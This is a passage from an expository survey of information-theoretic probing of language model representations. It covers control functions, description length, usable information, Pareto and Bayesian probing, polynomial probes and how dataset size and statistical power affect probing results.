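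Coarser rounding can make vectors identical. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) rounded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At 8 bits, all the sampled prompts still had different vectors, but at 4 bits, 1,713 pairs had identical ones. These cases involve long repetitions or very coarse rounding, and identical vectors lose information about grammar only if their grammatical tags differ. For ordinary sentences at normal precision, the premise that different inputs have different vectors is close enough to true.

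### One vector or the whole sentence

The proof concerns all of BERT's vectors for a sentence together, but a part-of-speech probe receives only one word's vector. Pimentel and colleagues handle this case by assuming that every word in every sentence has a unique vector, so that one vector is enough to identify the whole sentence. This assumption is reasonable for BERT because each word's vector depends on all the other words in the sentence.

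The assumption is false for decoder-only models, where a word's vector depends only on that word and the ones before it. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "love your neighbour". BERT can give it a different vector in each sentence, but GPT-2 must give it the same one because no words come before it. GPT-2's vector therefore doesn't contain enough information to determine the part of speech, although the full sentence does.

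A single vector from GPT-2 can hold less information about a word's tag than the whole sentence does, because GPT-2 computes the vector only from the text up to that word. Even so, mutual information doesn't measure what the model has learned. If different texts up to that word produce different vectors, the vector holds exactly the information in that text, whether or not the model has been trained.

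### Information that takes work to recover

The inverse function exists in theory, and recent studies show how long it takes to compute. Nikolaou and colleagues recover a text one token at a time by running candidate tokens through the model and keeping the one that reproduces the recorded vector. With GPT-2, their algorithm recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying the candidates in random order took more than an hour.

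Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used another search method on GPT-2. It recovered 66.9 per cent of ten-token prompts exactly, taking about 15 seconds per token, and a longer and wider search recovered 97.5 per cent, taking 27.5 seconds per token. Both methods need the model's weights and the vectors for every position in the text. Nikolaou and colleagues know of no efficient way to recover a text from its final vector alone, although their theorem implies that this vector identifies the text.

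Anyone who stores vectors from which text can be recovered should care about this, because they are in effect storing the user's text. Recoverability matters much less to a researcher who wants to know what GPT-2 has learned about grammar. That researcher could build an excellent probe by recovering the text and running the best available part-of-speech tagger on it. The probe's accuracy would then be the tagger's accuracy, and it would be the same for every layer from which the text is recoverable, even if GPT-2 had never separated nouns from verbs.

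Pimentel and colleagues recognize that probing results can also be read as showing that BERT makes grammatical information easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define that ease more rigorously. Their proof is therefore a good reason to avoid judging a representation by how much information it holds, but not a good reason to abandon probing.

### Control functions and information gain

Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless tried to estimate how much information BERT's vectors hold, compared with a baseline. They call the baseline a control function, written c, which turns a representation into a poorer one. In their experiments, it replaces BERT's vector for a word in its sentence with a fixed vector for the word type, so that "love" has the same vector everywhere. The information gain is what the original representation holds beyond this:

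G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R).

The data-processing inequality guarantees that G is never negative. If BERT's vector identifies the whole sentence, G equals the information that the rest of the sentence adds to what the word alone provides. Perfect probes would again measure a property of the language, in this case how ambiguous its words are.

The experiment used a multilingual version of BERT and grammatically annotated text in eleven languages. The main control was fastText, which learns one vector per word type from large amounts of text. The two tasks were part-of-speech tagging and dependency labelling, in which the probe receives the vectors of a word and its grammatical head and predicts the relation between them, such as subject or object. The gains in the table below are percentages of H(T) for each task.

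| Language | Training words (tags) | H(T) for tags, in bits | Bits left with BERT | Bits left with fastText | Gain on tags (%) | Gain on dependency labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −2.0 | 3.1 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −2.0 | 2.2 |
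| Indonesian | 97,495 | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.8 | 8.6 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −3.5 | 1.6 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.1 | 6.2 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −4.2 | 1.2 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 2.8 | 8.0 |

For English part-of-speech tags, the probe on BERT reduced the uncertainty from 3.61 bits to 0.23, and the probe on fastText reduced it to 0.39. BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of the original uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText on tags in only five of the eleven languages. On dependency labels, which depend more on context, it did better in all eleven, but by no more than about 12 per cent. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that most of the information needed for tagging is in the word itself, and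 that tagging is a poor task for studying what BERT adds.

The conclusion about tagging is reasonable, but the percentages understate BERT's contribution. In English, fastText left only 0.39 bits of uncertainty, and BERT removed about 41 per cent of that. The probe's accuracy rose from 90 to 95 per cent, halving its errors.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes reporting a probe's result as a share of the distance between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what a chosen part of the input can predict, and the ceiling is what the full input can predict. By the data-processing inequality, no probe can beat the ceiling on average.

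Garg tested the idea on small transformers that combine the results of simulated scientific studies. The probe had to predict the studies' total precision, which depends partly on how much their true effects differ. On data where random sampling error mattered more, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe's share of the range between them went from 78 to 82 per cent. The representation was about as good as before, and R² fell because the new data were less informative.

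A deeper problem with the BERT experiment is that its estimates depend on how much the probe manages to learn from the labelled examples. Besides fastText, Pimentel and colleagues tried two other controls, one-hot vectors with word embeddings that the probe could adjust in training, and fixed random vectors. As long as each word has its own vector, all three controls hold the same information about tags, which is whatever the word's identity reveals. Yet in English, fastText left 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the tag, one-hot vectors 0.64 and random vectors 0.72. Since the information is the same, this range of 0.33 bits must come from differences in how much the probes learned, and it is about twice BERT's gain over fastText.

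### Why some gains are negative

Six of the estimated gains on tags are below zero, although true gains cannot be. The estimate subtracts one probe's loss from another's, and each loss includes that probe's own shortfall:

estimated gain = true gain + KL(control probe) − KL(BERT probe).

The estimated gain from BERT over fastText can be negative if the BERT probe falls further short of its ideal than the fastText probe does and the difference exceeds the true gain. In Turkish the estimate is −0.13 bits, so the BERT probe's shortfall must be at least 0.13 bits larger than the fastText probe's. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data, but the amount of data alone does not predict the sign of the estimate, which was positive with 2,997 words of Marathi and negative with 162,584 words of Finnish.

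Positive estimates are no more reliable. Each probe's loss gives a lower bound on mutual information, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the gain. The true gain for English tags could be more or less than 0.16 bits, depending on which probe underestimated mutual information by more. A better probe on BERT raises the estimated gain and a better probe on the control lowers it, so even in a search for the best probes, an improvement to one can move the estimate further from the true gain.

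### Are control functions and control tasks equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz noticed that the error in the gain has nearly the same form as the error in selectivity. In both methods, the researcher can subtract the loss on the real task from the loss on a control. If the control is completely random, either difference equals

I(T;R) + KL(control probe) − KL(real probe),

apart from a constant. On this basis, Zhu and Rudzicz call the two methods equivalent.

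The result holds under three conditions. The researcher must measure selectivity with losses, whereas Hewitt and Liang used accuracy. The probes must come equally close to the true probabilities in both methods. Finally, random labels must be fully independent of the representation, and randomized representations must be fully independent of the real tags.

The original methods do not meet the last condition. Control tasks fail it because each word keeps its random label, and the fastText control is not random either. In English, a probe using only fastText removed 3.22 of the 3.61 bits of uncertainty about the tags. Subtracting the fastText control leaves roughly the contribution of context, while subtracting a truly random control would leave all the information in the representation. The equivalence therefore does not hold for the controls that researchers had used.

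In Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments, both criteria favoured a little weight decay and often a single hidden layer of 40 to 80 units, although their overall rankings correlated weakly.

### What changes with limited data

Pimentel and Cotterell, who had both worked on the BERT experiment, revised the theory behind it a year later in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They point out that mutual information is defined for an observer who already knows the true probabilities, whereas a probe has to learn them from examples. With unlimited data and computation, they write, "there is no point in using pre-trained functions" such as BERT, because a learner could work from the sentence directly.

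Bayesian mutual information depends on the number of labelled examples, N. It compares two predictors that have seen the same N examples. One uses the representation, and the other ignores it and relies on how often each label occurred in those examples. The measure is the second predictor's loss minus the first's. With enough data and a suitable probe, it approaches ordinary mutual information.

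The data-processing inequality does not apply to this measure. BERT can make a sentence more informative to a learner with few examples, even though it adds no information in the ordinary sense. A representation can also have a negative value if the learner would predict better without it.

Pimentel and Cotterell estimated the measure for four languages, with training sets that ranged from one example to a whole annotated collection. On English tags, random word vectors started well behind fastText but slowly approached it as the data grew, which the theory predicts for representations that hold the same information. On English dependency labels, BERT and the related models RoBERTa and ALBERT had negative values when there were few examples, because the probes overfitted the models' high-dimensional vectors and predicted worse than simple label counts did. FastText's value was positive even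 with few examples.

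## Measuring how easily a property can be extracted

Mutual information is the same for a trained and an untrained network if both preserve their whole input, and probing accuracy often differs only slightly between the two. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, point out that earlier studies had to use a smaller probe or fewer labelled examples to find clear differences. Both changes limit the effort available for learning the task. They proposed measuring that effort directly to show how easily a probe can extract the property.

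### Description length

Their measure comes from data compression. Suppose two people have the same list of word vectors, but only one of them, the sender, knows each word's part of speech. The sender wants to transmit the tags to the receiver in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct tag a probability of q, the sender needs −log₂ q bits for that tag. That is 1 bit when q is 0.5 but only 0.15 bits when q is 0.9, so a good probe shortens the message. But the receiver doesn't start with the trained probe, so the description length is the total number of bits needed to convey both the tags and the probe.

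The online code conveys the probe indirectly. The two people agree in advance on the probe's design, starting weights and training procedure, and they divide the tags into blocks. The sender transmits the first block without a probe, treating all K tags as equally likely, which costs log₂ K bits per tag. The receiver now knows these tags, so both people can train the same probe on them. The sender uses that probe's probabilities to encode the second block. Both then train a new probe on the first two blocks, the sender uses it to encode the third, and so on. The total length is

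L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(tags in block i + 1 | their representations),

where t₁ is the number of tags in the first block and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. The sum covers every block after the first.

A researcher can calculate the code length without sending a message, by training probes on growing shares of the data and adding up each probe's loss on the next block. Voita and Titov's first block held 0.1 per cent of the data, and each of the ten later blocks roughly doubled the total covered so far.

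In an example with invented numbers, there are 800 words and four possible tags, so encoding a tag takes 2 bits without a probe. After training on all 800 words, a probe labels 95 per cent of held-out words correctly, with an average loss of 0.15 bits, whether it uses representation A or representation B.

| Tags sent | Tags used to train the probe | A: bits per tag | A: total bits | B: bits per tag | B: total bits |
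|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.5 | 150 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.4 | 160 |
| All | | | 390 | | 710 |

A and B give the same final accuracy, but B's code is almost twice as long because the probe needs more examples to learn the tags from B. If the receiver already had the final probe, the 800 tags would take 800 × 0.15 = 120 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the rest, 270 bits for A and 590 for B, as the length of the probe's description. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) also compares the online code with the finished model's loss on new data.

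Voita and Titov's other method, the variational code, transmits the probe's weights explicitly. It gives each weight a probability distribution instead of an exact value, because a weight that need not be precise costs fewer bits. The length is

L = KL(β ‖ α) + expected loss in bits,

where α is the distribution of weights that both people assume in advance, β is the distribution after training, and KL measures how far β has moved from α. The training method used here also removes hidden units that the probe does not need.

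### Real and random tags on ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment, including its control task with random tags. Their probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
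| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate with random tags than with real ones. These vectors ignore context, and context matters for real tags but not for random ones. But the code for the random tags was much longer, because the probe had to learn them word by word. The variational code gave similar results. For layer 1, it left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers with the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 with the random tags.

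Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten MLP designs on the word vectors. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Which layer had the higher accuracy also depended on the random starting point. With one, accuracy was 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2, and with another it was 97.38% and 97.48%. The code was clearly shorter for layer 1 with all five starting points. But all ten designs had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units, so the test provides little evidence about very different probes.

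Hewitt and Liang's selectivity favoured layer 2, whereas description length favours layer 1. They disagree because selectivity subtracts accuracy on the control task, not because description length replaces accuracy with code length. Subtracting the real task's code length from the control task's gives 419 kilobits for layer 1 and 602 for layer 2, so layer 2 would again score higher.

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the word vectors. On layer 1, a probe for naming the type of a phrase was 86.4 per cent accurate with the trained network and 77.6 per cent with the copy. The online code was 570 kilobits long for the trained network and 1,081 for the copy. They conclude that the two codes agree and that layer 1 is better than layer 2 on all seven tasks, but their figures contain exceptions. For named entities and for relations between entities, the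 variational code is shorter on layer 1 but the online code is slightly shorter on layer 2. For coreference, which asks whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the variational code on layer 2 is longer for the trained network than for the copy. Small differences in description length can therefore depend on the choice of code.

### Usable information

Description length measures the cost of learning a probe. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead limit which predictors an observer may use. They call the permitted set V. It might contain all linear probes, for example, or all MLPs of a certain size. The V-entropy H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve on property Y when it receives X, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest loss without X. Usable information is the difference:

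I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

The set V must allow predictors to ignore X, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors of a numerical property, with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information is proportional to R².

Processing can increase usable information, although it can't increase mutual information. Suppose that two activations are each high or low at random, and a word is a verb if exactly one of them is high. Together the activations determine whether the word is a verb, so they have 1 bit of mutual information with that label. A linear probe can't express the rule and does no better than guessing, so the linearly usable information is 0. If the next layer outputs 1 when exactly one activation is high and 0 otherwise, the mutual information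 is still 1 bit, but a linear probe can now use all of it. Xu and colleagues make the same point with an encrypted message, which becomes useful to a reader only after decryption.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error that depends on the flexibility of V and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. But the definition assumes the observer already has the best predictor in V. Two representations can therefore have the same usable information even if a probe needs a hundred examples to learn the property from one and a million to learn it from the other.

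Researchers can also measure what a layer adds to an earlier one. As Garg explains, Hewitt and colleagues did this in 2021 by training one probe on a model's word vectors and another on the word vectors joined to a deeper layer's output. The difference in loss estimates the usable information that the deeper layer adds. Probing the layers separately can understate this amount, because the deeper layer may have discarded information about word identity while adding information about context. Joining the vectors avoids this problem, and Hewitt and colleagues found that deeper layers added more than separate comparisons had suggested.

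### Accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues argue that no single probe compares representations fairly, because the simplest probes favour one-hot vectors and the most accurate ones measure how well the task can be done. They therefore train many probes on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The area under the curve these optimal probes form, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarizes the representation in one number.

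The result depends on how researchers define complexity. For linear probes, Pimentel and colleagues used the rank of the weight matrix and its nuclear norm, a measure of how large the weights are. For MLPs, they trained the same architecture on randomly shuffled tags and recorded its training accuracy. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, this procedure shuffles the tags of individual word occurrences, so it measures how much the probe can memorize.

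In tests of part-of-speech tagging with linear probes, with complexity measured by the nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot vectors together beat BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues took this as a sign that the task was too easy, since a dictionary of the tags seen in training labelled 86 per cent of English words correctly. They then tried dependency parsing, in which the probe must find each word's grammatical head. In English, the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 and fastText scored 0.27.

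Pimentel and colleagues object that description length depends on the distribution assumed for the probe's weights, which a researcher could choose to favour particular probes. This objection applies to the variational code. The online code needs no such distribution, but its length depends on how quickly the chosen probe learns. Pareto curves avoid relying on one probe, but they still depend on which range of probes is tested and how complexity is measured.

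### The probe as a learner with limited data

Pimentel and Cotterell argue that researchers should define ease of extraction by how much a learner can extract from a given number of examples, not by how simple the probe is. Their Bayesian mutual information measures how much the representation reduces the learner's loss after N labelled examples. The learner starts with a prior distribution over its weights and updates it on those examples. In the invented example above, if the four tags are equally common, the value after 100 examples is about 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits for representation A and 0.5 bits for B. After 800 examples, it is about 1.85 bits for both.

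Pimentel and Cotterell report the whole curve, which shows both the early difference and the later tie. If the learner cannot represent the true probabilities, under suitable conditions the curve approaches the usable information for the learner's set of predictors rather than mutual information.

On English parts of speech, the curves showed that the tags were easier to extract from ALBERT than from BERT or RoBERTa. Pimentel and Cotterell concluded that tagging is not too easy for probing, because it is still difficult with few examples. However, the curves depend on the learner's initial assumptions. In practice they also depend on an approximation, since exact updating is impossible for an MLP and Pimentel and Cotterell instead trained ordinary MLPs with a penalty on large weights.

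### Rankings that change with the amount of data

The main objection to both accuracy and description length is that either can favour one representation on a small dataset and another on a large one. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) makes this objection by plotting a probe's loss on new data against the number of labelled examples used to train it. A standard probing result is the height of this curve at one dataset size, and online description length is the area under the curve up to that size. If the curves for two representations cross, the representation that either measure favours can depend on the dataset size.

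Whitney and colleagues illustrate this with a parity task. The input is a string of d random bits, and the label is 1 if a fixed but unknown subset of them contains an odd number of ones. One representation is a single bit that equals the label except for random errors. The other is the raw string. Suppose d is 100 and the single bit is wrong 10 per cent of the time. A probe that uses the single bit reaches about 90 per cent accuracy almost immediately but then stops improving. A probe that solves linear equations on the raw string is at chance until it has about 100 examples, and then it is almost always right.

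The raw string also starts to score better than the single bit at about 100 examples when measured by accuracy, but only after a little more than 200 when measured by description length. Encoding a label takes about 0.47 bits with the single bit, however many examples there are, while with the raw string it takes 1 bit for each of the first 100 or so labels and almost nothing afterwards.

The same happened with real data. Whitney and colleagues trained MLP probes to recognize handwritten digits from three representations: the output of a network trained on photographs, the raw pixels, and an eight-number summary from an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Lower scores are better.

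| Labelled examples | Measure | Photograph network | Raw pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Loss | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| 60 | Description length | 122.8 | 147.3 | 93.8 |
| 31,936 | Loss | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 31,936 | Description length | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |

The autoencoder was best with 60 examples, and the photograph network was best with 31,936. At the larger size, the pixels had a lower loss than the autoencoder but a slightly longer code, because the code length also included the pixels' higher losses with fewer training examples.

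In Whitney and colleagues' part-of-speech experiment, ELMo's word vectors had the shortest description length with 461 examples, and its first recurrent layer had the shortest with 474,838. The first recurrent layer had the lowest loss at both sizes, but at the smaller size its loss was 0.74 and the next lowest was 0.75.

### Choosing a target loss

Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss, ε, and measuring how much it takes to reach it. Their simpler measure, ε sample complexity, is the smallest number of examples with which the probe's expected loss is ε or less. The other, surplus description length, adds up only the loss above the target:

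SDL = Σ max(0, L(n) − ε),

where L(n) is the expected loss after n examples. In the invented example, with ε = 0.3 bits, the probe reaches the target after 200 examples with A and, among the sizes tried, after 800 with B. The surplus is 190 bits for A and 470 for B. As long as the loss stays below the target, more data will not change these numbers, whereas ordinary description length keeps growing.

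If the dataset is too small, both measures give only a lower bound. On the part-of-speech task, 461 examples were too few for any ELMo layer to reach a target of 0.1. With the full dataset, the first recurrent layer reached the target at 237,967 examples and the second at 474,838, but the word vectors did not reach it.

Pimentel and Cotterell object that surplus description length also grows without limit as data accumulate. This happens when the target is the lowest loss theoretically possible, because a probe with continuously adjustable weights may approach that loss too slowly for the sum of its excess losses to stay finite. If the target is higher and the probe eventually reaches it, the sum is finite.

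The choice of target can still reverse the ranking. In the digit experiment, a target of 0.8 would favour the autoencoder, which had met it with 60 examples while the other two had not. With a target of 0.1, the photograph network needed 3,395 examples and the autoencoder more than 31,936. Whitney and colleagues recommend that researchers train a large model on the raw inputs and use its loss as the target, which at least prevents them from choosing a target to suit a favoured representation. Someone building a system can set the target according to the accuracy the system needs.

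The researcher must also choose the task and the probing algorithm. The algorithm matters in the parity example because solving equations finds the rule easily, but gradient descent, which is normally used to train probes, may not. Whitney and colleagues suggest combining several algorithms. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023) does this for description length by letting the code switch between probes as the data grow. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) instead picks the best probe for each representation using a Bayesian score that balances fit against complexity. Both methods make the result depend less on any one probe, but the researcher still has to choose which probes to include.

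### Changing a network's internal coordinates

A score can also depend on arbitrary features of the representation. Multiplying a network's final activations by an invertible matrix and the output weights by its inverse changes the individual activations but leaves every output the same. A property that could be read from one activation may now be spread over hundreds, so a probe that reads only one activation would fail.

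In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) ask which families of probes avoid this problem. They first prove a converse. Suppose two networks with final layers of equal width give identical output scores, and their activations and output weights use every available dimension. Then their final activations can differ only by an invertible linear map, plus a constant shift if the output layer has biases. Such a change of coordinates is called affine.

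Therefore, for every probe in a stable family and every affine change of coordinates, the family must also contain a probe that gives the same scores in the new coordinates. Lee and Kondor also require the family to be shallow, meaning that every probe is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of functions. They prove that the only families of single-score probes that meet both conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds squares of activations and products of two activations.

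MLPs of a fixed size fall outside the theorem because the sum of two of them may need more hidden units, so they do not meet this definition of shallowness. They are still stable under an affine change, because the first layer can absorb it by adjusting its weights.

In one experiment, Lee and Kondor hid two yes-or-no features in 64 activations and trained probes to predict whether the features were equal. Linear probes scored 50.1 per cent, about chance, and quadratic probes scored 100 per cent. In another experiment, they changed the coordinates and converted the weights of a full quadratic probe to match. Its predictions stayed the same to within about 10⁻¹¹, but a probe restricted to the 50 terms that had worked best in the old coordinates fell to an R² of −18.3.

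They also tested whether subjects and verbs agree in number, using three Pythia models. This task was designed to suit degree-2 probes, because agreement depends on a combination of two features. In the largest model, a linear combination of simple probe scores reached an AUROC of 0.755, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A full quadratic probe reached 0.872, and a restricted quadratic probe built around a single product of two weighted sums reached 0.955. The full quadratic probe overfitted, so a stable family can still contain probes that learn badly from limited data.

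Even with a stable family, the measurement can depend on the scale of the activations. If every activation becomes ten times larger, a linear probe can give the same scores with weights a tenth of the size, which lowers any penalty on large weights. This affects the nuclear norm in Pareto probing, the variational code with a fixed assumption about the weights, and the weight penalty in Pimentel and Cotterell's experiments. Rescaling does not change the rank of a linear probe's weight matrix, or the linearly usable information if V contains all linear probes. In their digit experiments, Whitney and colleagues gave every representation zero mean and unit variance before probing, which removes differences of scale but not every affine change.

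Lee and Kondor's argument starts from the final layer, where the output depends linearly on the activations. They acknowledge that middle layers, which researchers often probe, may have different symmetries. Linear probes are therefore better justified at the final layer than elsewhere, but even there the theorem does not determine which degree to choose.

### Which dependences remain

The measures differ mainly in how they treat the probe and the probing dataset, particularly the dataset's size. These are two of the four arguments in Belinkov's notation.

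| Measure | Dependence on the probe | Dependence on the size of the probing dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | Counts the cost of learning the probe, but its design and training still matter | Remains, and can reverse rankings |
| Usable information | Made explicit as the permitted set V | Removed from the definition, but not from estimates |
| Pareto probing | Made explicit as a curve over many probes | Remains |
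| Bayesian mutual information | Remains, through the learner's design and assumptions | Made explicit as a curve over N |
| ε sample complexity and surplus description length | Remains, through the probing algorithm | Removed once there are enough data to reach the chosen target |
| Polynomial probes | Narrowed to a choice of degree | Remains |

All of these measures still depend on what the probing dataset contains, so a different mix of sentences or tags can change each of them. Belinkov notes that description length depends on all four arguments, just as accuracy does.

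The dependence on the original model is partly intended, since researchers want to study that model. Polynomial probes remove one unwanted part of this dependence, the effect of the choice of coordinates at the final layer, but other differences between models still affect the results. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty training runs, found that a measure based on description length differed between models with fewer than 100 million parameters and larger ones. The original dataset also affects every measure through the model's weights, and none of the measures separates the dataset's influence from that of the model's design.

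## How the probing dataset changes the result

Changing the labelled examples can change the result even when the network, the probe and the measure stay the same. If there are too few examples, one layer can look better than another by chance. If they are badly chosen, the probe can predict the label from something that is only correlated with it, such as the length of the text. A researcher who tries many layers and reports the one with the highest test score will usually overstate how good that layer is.

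### Chance variation in a test score

Suppose a probe labels 90 per cent of 1,000 test items correctly. If the items are a random sample, the standard error of this accuracy, which is roughly how far it typically falls from the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar items, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.0095,

or 0.95 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 88.1 to 91.9.

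Suppose probes score 90 per cent on one layer and 91 per cent on the next. With a separate set of 1,000 items for each layer, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points, so a one-point lead could easily be chance. Researchers usually test both layers on the same items, which is more precise. The standard test for this case, McNemar's test, uses only the items that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. If 40 of the 1,000 items are of this kind, a one-point lead means that they split 25 to 15. The test statistic is (25 − 15)² / (25 + 15) = 2.5, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. With 10,000 items and the same proportions, the split is 250 to 150, the statistic is 25, and the lead is very unlikely to be chance.

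These calculations understate the uncertainty. Words from the same document resemble each other, so 1,000 words from ten documents provide less information than 1,000 words from 1,000 documents. The standard error also doesn't account for how the score can change when the probe is trained with different examples or starting weights.

### How many examples a comparison needs

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, found that common probing datasets range from fewer than 200 examples to more than 100,000. They proposed a way to estimate how many examples a comparison needs. The researcher runs a small pilot study with two set-ups, such as the same probe on two networks, and takes half the difference in accuracy as a margin. The researcher then uses a theorem from learning theory to calculate how many training examples should bring each trained probe within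 that margin of the best possible probe of its kind, so that the ranking of the two set-ups holds.

The theorem applies to a finite set of |F| possible probes. With n training examples and a probability of at least 1 − δ, the margin is

√(2 ln(2|F|/δ) / n).

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property has one weight for each of the D activations and one constant, and a computer typically stores each of these D + 1 numbers in 32 bits. Each number can then take 2³² values, and the options for separate numbers multiply, so there are 2 raised to the power 32(D + 1) possible probes. Zhu and colleagues mistakenly count 2³² × (D + 1), which is like counting 2 × 3 = 6 settings for three on-off switches instead of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

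In their example, where D is 4,096, n is 65,536 and δ is 10⁻⁸, the incorrect count gives a margin of 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points. The correct count gives about 1.67, and since two accuracies cannot differ by more than 1, the theorem guarantees nothing. The number of examples needed for a margin of 0.05 rises from 40,000 to about 73 million. Real probes do not need that many, because the theorem covers the worst case, but the recommended dataset sizes lose their theoretical basis. The recommendation for one comparison also ranged from 158,315 to 4,600,037 training examples depending on the pilot data, because the formula divides by the square of a small and noisy difference.

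The paper's simulations of statistical power do not rely on this theorem. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 0.8. Zhu and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of test items, applied McNemar's test and counted how often the result was significant. Their comparisons included BERT and GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors.

| Comparison | Task | Test items needed for a power of 0.8 |
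|---|---|---|
| BERT and a copy damaged by training on scrambled text | Detecting swapped words | 256 |
| BERT and GloVe | Tense | 4,096 (1,024 were too few) |
| GloVe with and without random noise of variance 0.1 | Tense | 1,024 |
| GloVe with and without random noise of variance 0.03 | Tense | Up to 16,384 |
| Linear probe and MLP on BERT | Sentence length | 3,072 |
| Linear probe and MLP on BERT | Detecting swapped words | More than 16,384 |

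The damaged copy of BERT was easy to detect because its accuracy was 9 to 15 points lower. BERT and GloVe differed by only 1 to 5 points on tense, and detecting this difference took 16 times as many test items. The training set was always four times as large as the test set, so these figures reflect better-trained probes as well as more precise tests. Zhu and colleagues conclude from the last row that the two probes do not differ on that task, but there could be a difference too small to detect.

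### Words that the probe has already seen

More data will not help if an easy cue predicts the label, because the probe will learn the cue more reliably. The most obvious cue is the word itself. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, looked for this cue in 17 edge probing datasets covering ten tasks. In edge probing, the probe receives the vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicts a label, such as the kind of name or the grammatical relation between two words.

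Ray Choudhury and Kalra measured the share of test items that a probe could label by memorizing the training data. They define these as items that occur in the training data with only one label. The share was 97.1 per cent for parts of speech in the Penn Treebank but 3.4 per cent for SemEval, a dataset of relations between nouns. The first figure seems too high for that definition, since many common English words have several tags. It may also include words with several tags in the training data, as long as the correct one is among them.

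The study trained probes on BERT and on a copy with random weights, then removed the memorizable items from the test sets. The table shows results for an MLP probe. The accuracies on the full test sets were calculated from the filtered accuracies and the reported percentage drops.

| Dataset and task | Memorizable items (%) | BERT, full test set (%) | BERT, filtered (%) | Random copy, full test set (%) | Random copy, filtered (%) |
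|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, parts of speech | 97.1 | 97.1 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 48.8 |
| OntoNotes, names | 70.5 | 89.3 | 84.6 | 59.7 | 38.5 |
| Penn Treebank, type of grammatical relation | 62.2 | 93.1 | 86.9 | 65.2 | 44.1 |
| Penn Treebank, whether two words are related | 68.0 | 90.1 | 86.7 | 82.2 | 80.1 |
| SemEval, relations between nouns | 3.4 | 65.5 | 65.0 | 26.1 | 26.0 |

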